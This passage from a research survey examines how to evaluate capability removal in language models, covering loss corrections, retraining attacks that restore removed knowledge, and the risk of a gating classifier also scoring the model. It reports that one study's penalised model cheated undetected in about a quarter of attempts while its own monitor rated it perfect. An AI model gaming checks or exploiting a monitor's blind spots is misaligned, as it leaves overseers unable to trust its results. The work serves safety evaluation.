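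Shilov and colleagues correct for this by adding a trained number to the score of each of the 50,257 entries in the model's vocabulary. In the example, adding 10 to the score of every Spanish word brings the loss back to 1.6. Each entry's number is the same in every context, so the correction can undo a blanket suppression but can't supply grammar or meaning. Any remaining loss is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge. They train the numbers to minimise the Spanish loss plus 100 times the English loss, which stops the correction from improving Spanish at the expense of English. They apply the same procedure to every model, including the filtered ones.

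The correction misses remaining knowledge of Spanish if ablation suppresses Spanish only in some contexts, or if raising the probability of Spanish words would disturb English predictions. In both cases, the loss stays high.

An average loss can also hide an uneven result, in which a few words have an enormous loss and the rest barely change, so the developer has to look at which words became harder to predict. Shilov and colleagues checked the loss word by word and found a broad, moderate rise across biology text. In Roland and colleagues' modular models, the rise was concentrated in a small number of specialist words. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a model learns most of the ordinary words in a virology paper from general text.

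### Trying to bring the ability back

Retraining is a tougher test than measuring loss. Glarou and Jaggi compared their combination of filtering and gradient ascent with RMU applied to a filtered model. In models with 521 million parameters, RMU looked slightly better before retraining, with a larger rise in loss on the answers to medical questions (5.10, against 4.79). But the RMU model needed only 0.16 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text, while the model trained with their combined method needed 1.58 million.

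The developer can count the tokens needed to reach a fixed loss, as Glarou and Jaggi did, or give every model the same amount of retraining and compare the results. Roland and colleagues chose the second method, using 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, from each removed subject. They kept the version of the model with the lowest loss, so that overtraining wouldn't make a model look resistant.

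A weak retraining attack can make any method look good, so Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that restored each model fastest. They also continued the attack after their largest models had caught up. By then, the advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared, but the advantage over document filtering remained, a difference they would have missed if they had measured only the catch-up point. A model that is worse at everything also takes longer to retrain, so Shilov and colleagues repeated their test from checkpoints with equal general ability.

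For a gate with a suspected blind spot, the most informative retraining data would be target subjects that the gate catches well. If performance on the missed subject then improves faster than in a model that never saw that subject, the deployed parameters probably kept some knowledge of it.

### Keeping the gate out of the final score

The classifier that gated the training data should not also score the finished model, because it will miss the same behaviour both times. Ward and colleagues' penalised model cheated undetected in about 26% of attempts, yet its own monitor would have given it a perfect score. A person reading 20 random attempts would have had a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one cheat.

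The same problem can come from the test data. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the topic classifier that labelled the training articles also decided which articles went into the biology test set. The test set therefore left out the biology that the gate had missed, which was in articles with other labels. Their bilingual experiment avoids this because the researchers knew the language of every story.

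Glarou and Jaggi likewise used their classifier to sort the held-out web documents into medical and general test sets. Any medical document the classifier missed would count as general text, so medical knowledge that a model was supposed to lack could improve its general score. They limited the problem by also testing on medical research papers and published medical exams, which did not depend on the classifier.

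A second language model can only partly check a gate, because it may share the first one's errors, as Wong and colleagues' judges seemed to. Evidence that doesn't come from a language model is safer. For example, Ward and colleagues ran the puzzle solutions against a hidden test that the model couldn't edit, and they read transcripts from their 32-billion-parameter model themselves.

| Test | Studies that ran it |
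|---|---|
| Data with no target examples | Li and colleagues |
| Random removal of an equal amount | Li and colleagues |
| Ablation without routing | Ward and colleagues |
| Random misses | Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues, Ward and colleagues |
| Misses of whole kinds | Ward and colleagues |
| Random false positives | Shilov and colleagues |
| False positives concentrated in one ordinary subject | None of these |
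| Varying amounts of target data in the confident ordinary set | None of these |
| Retraining the removed ability | Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues, Glarou and Jaggi |
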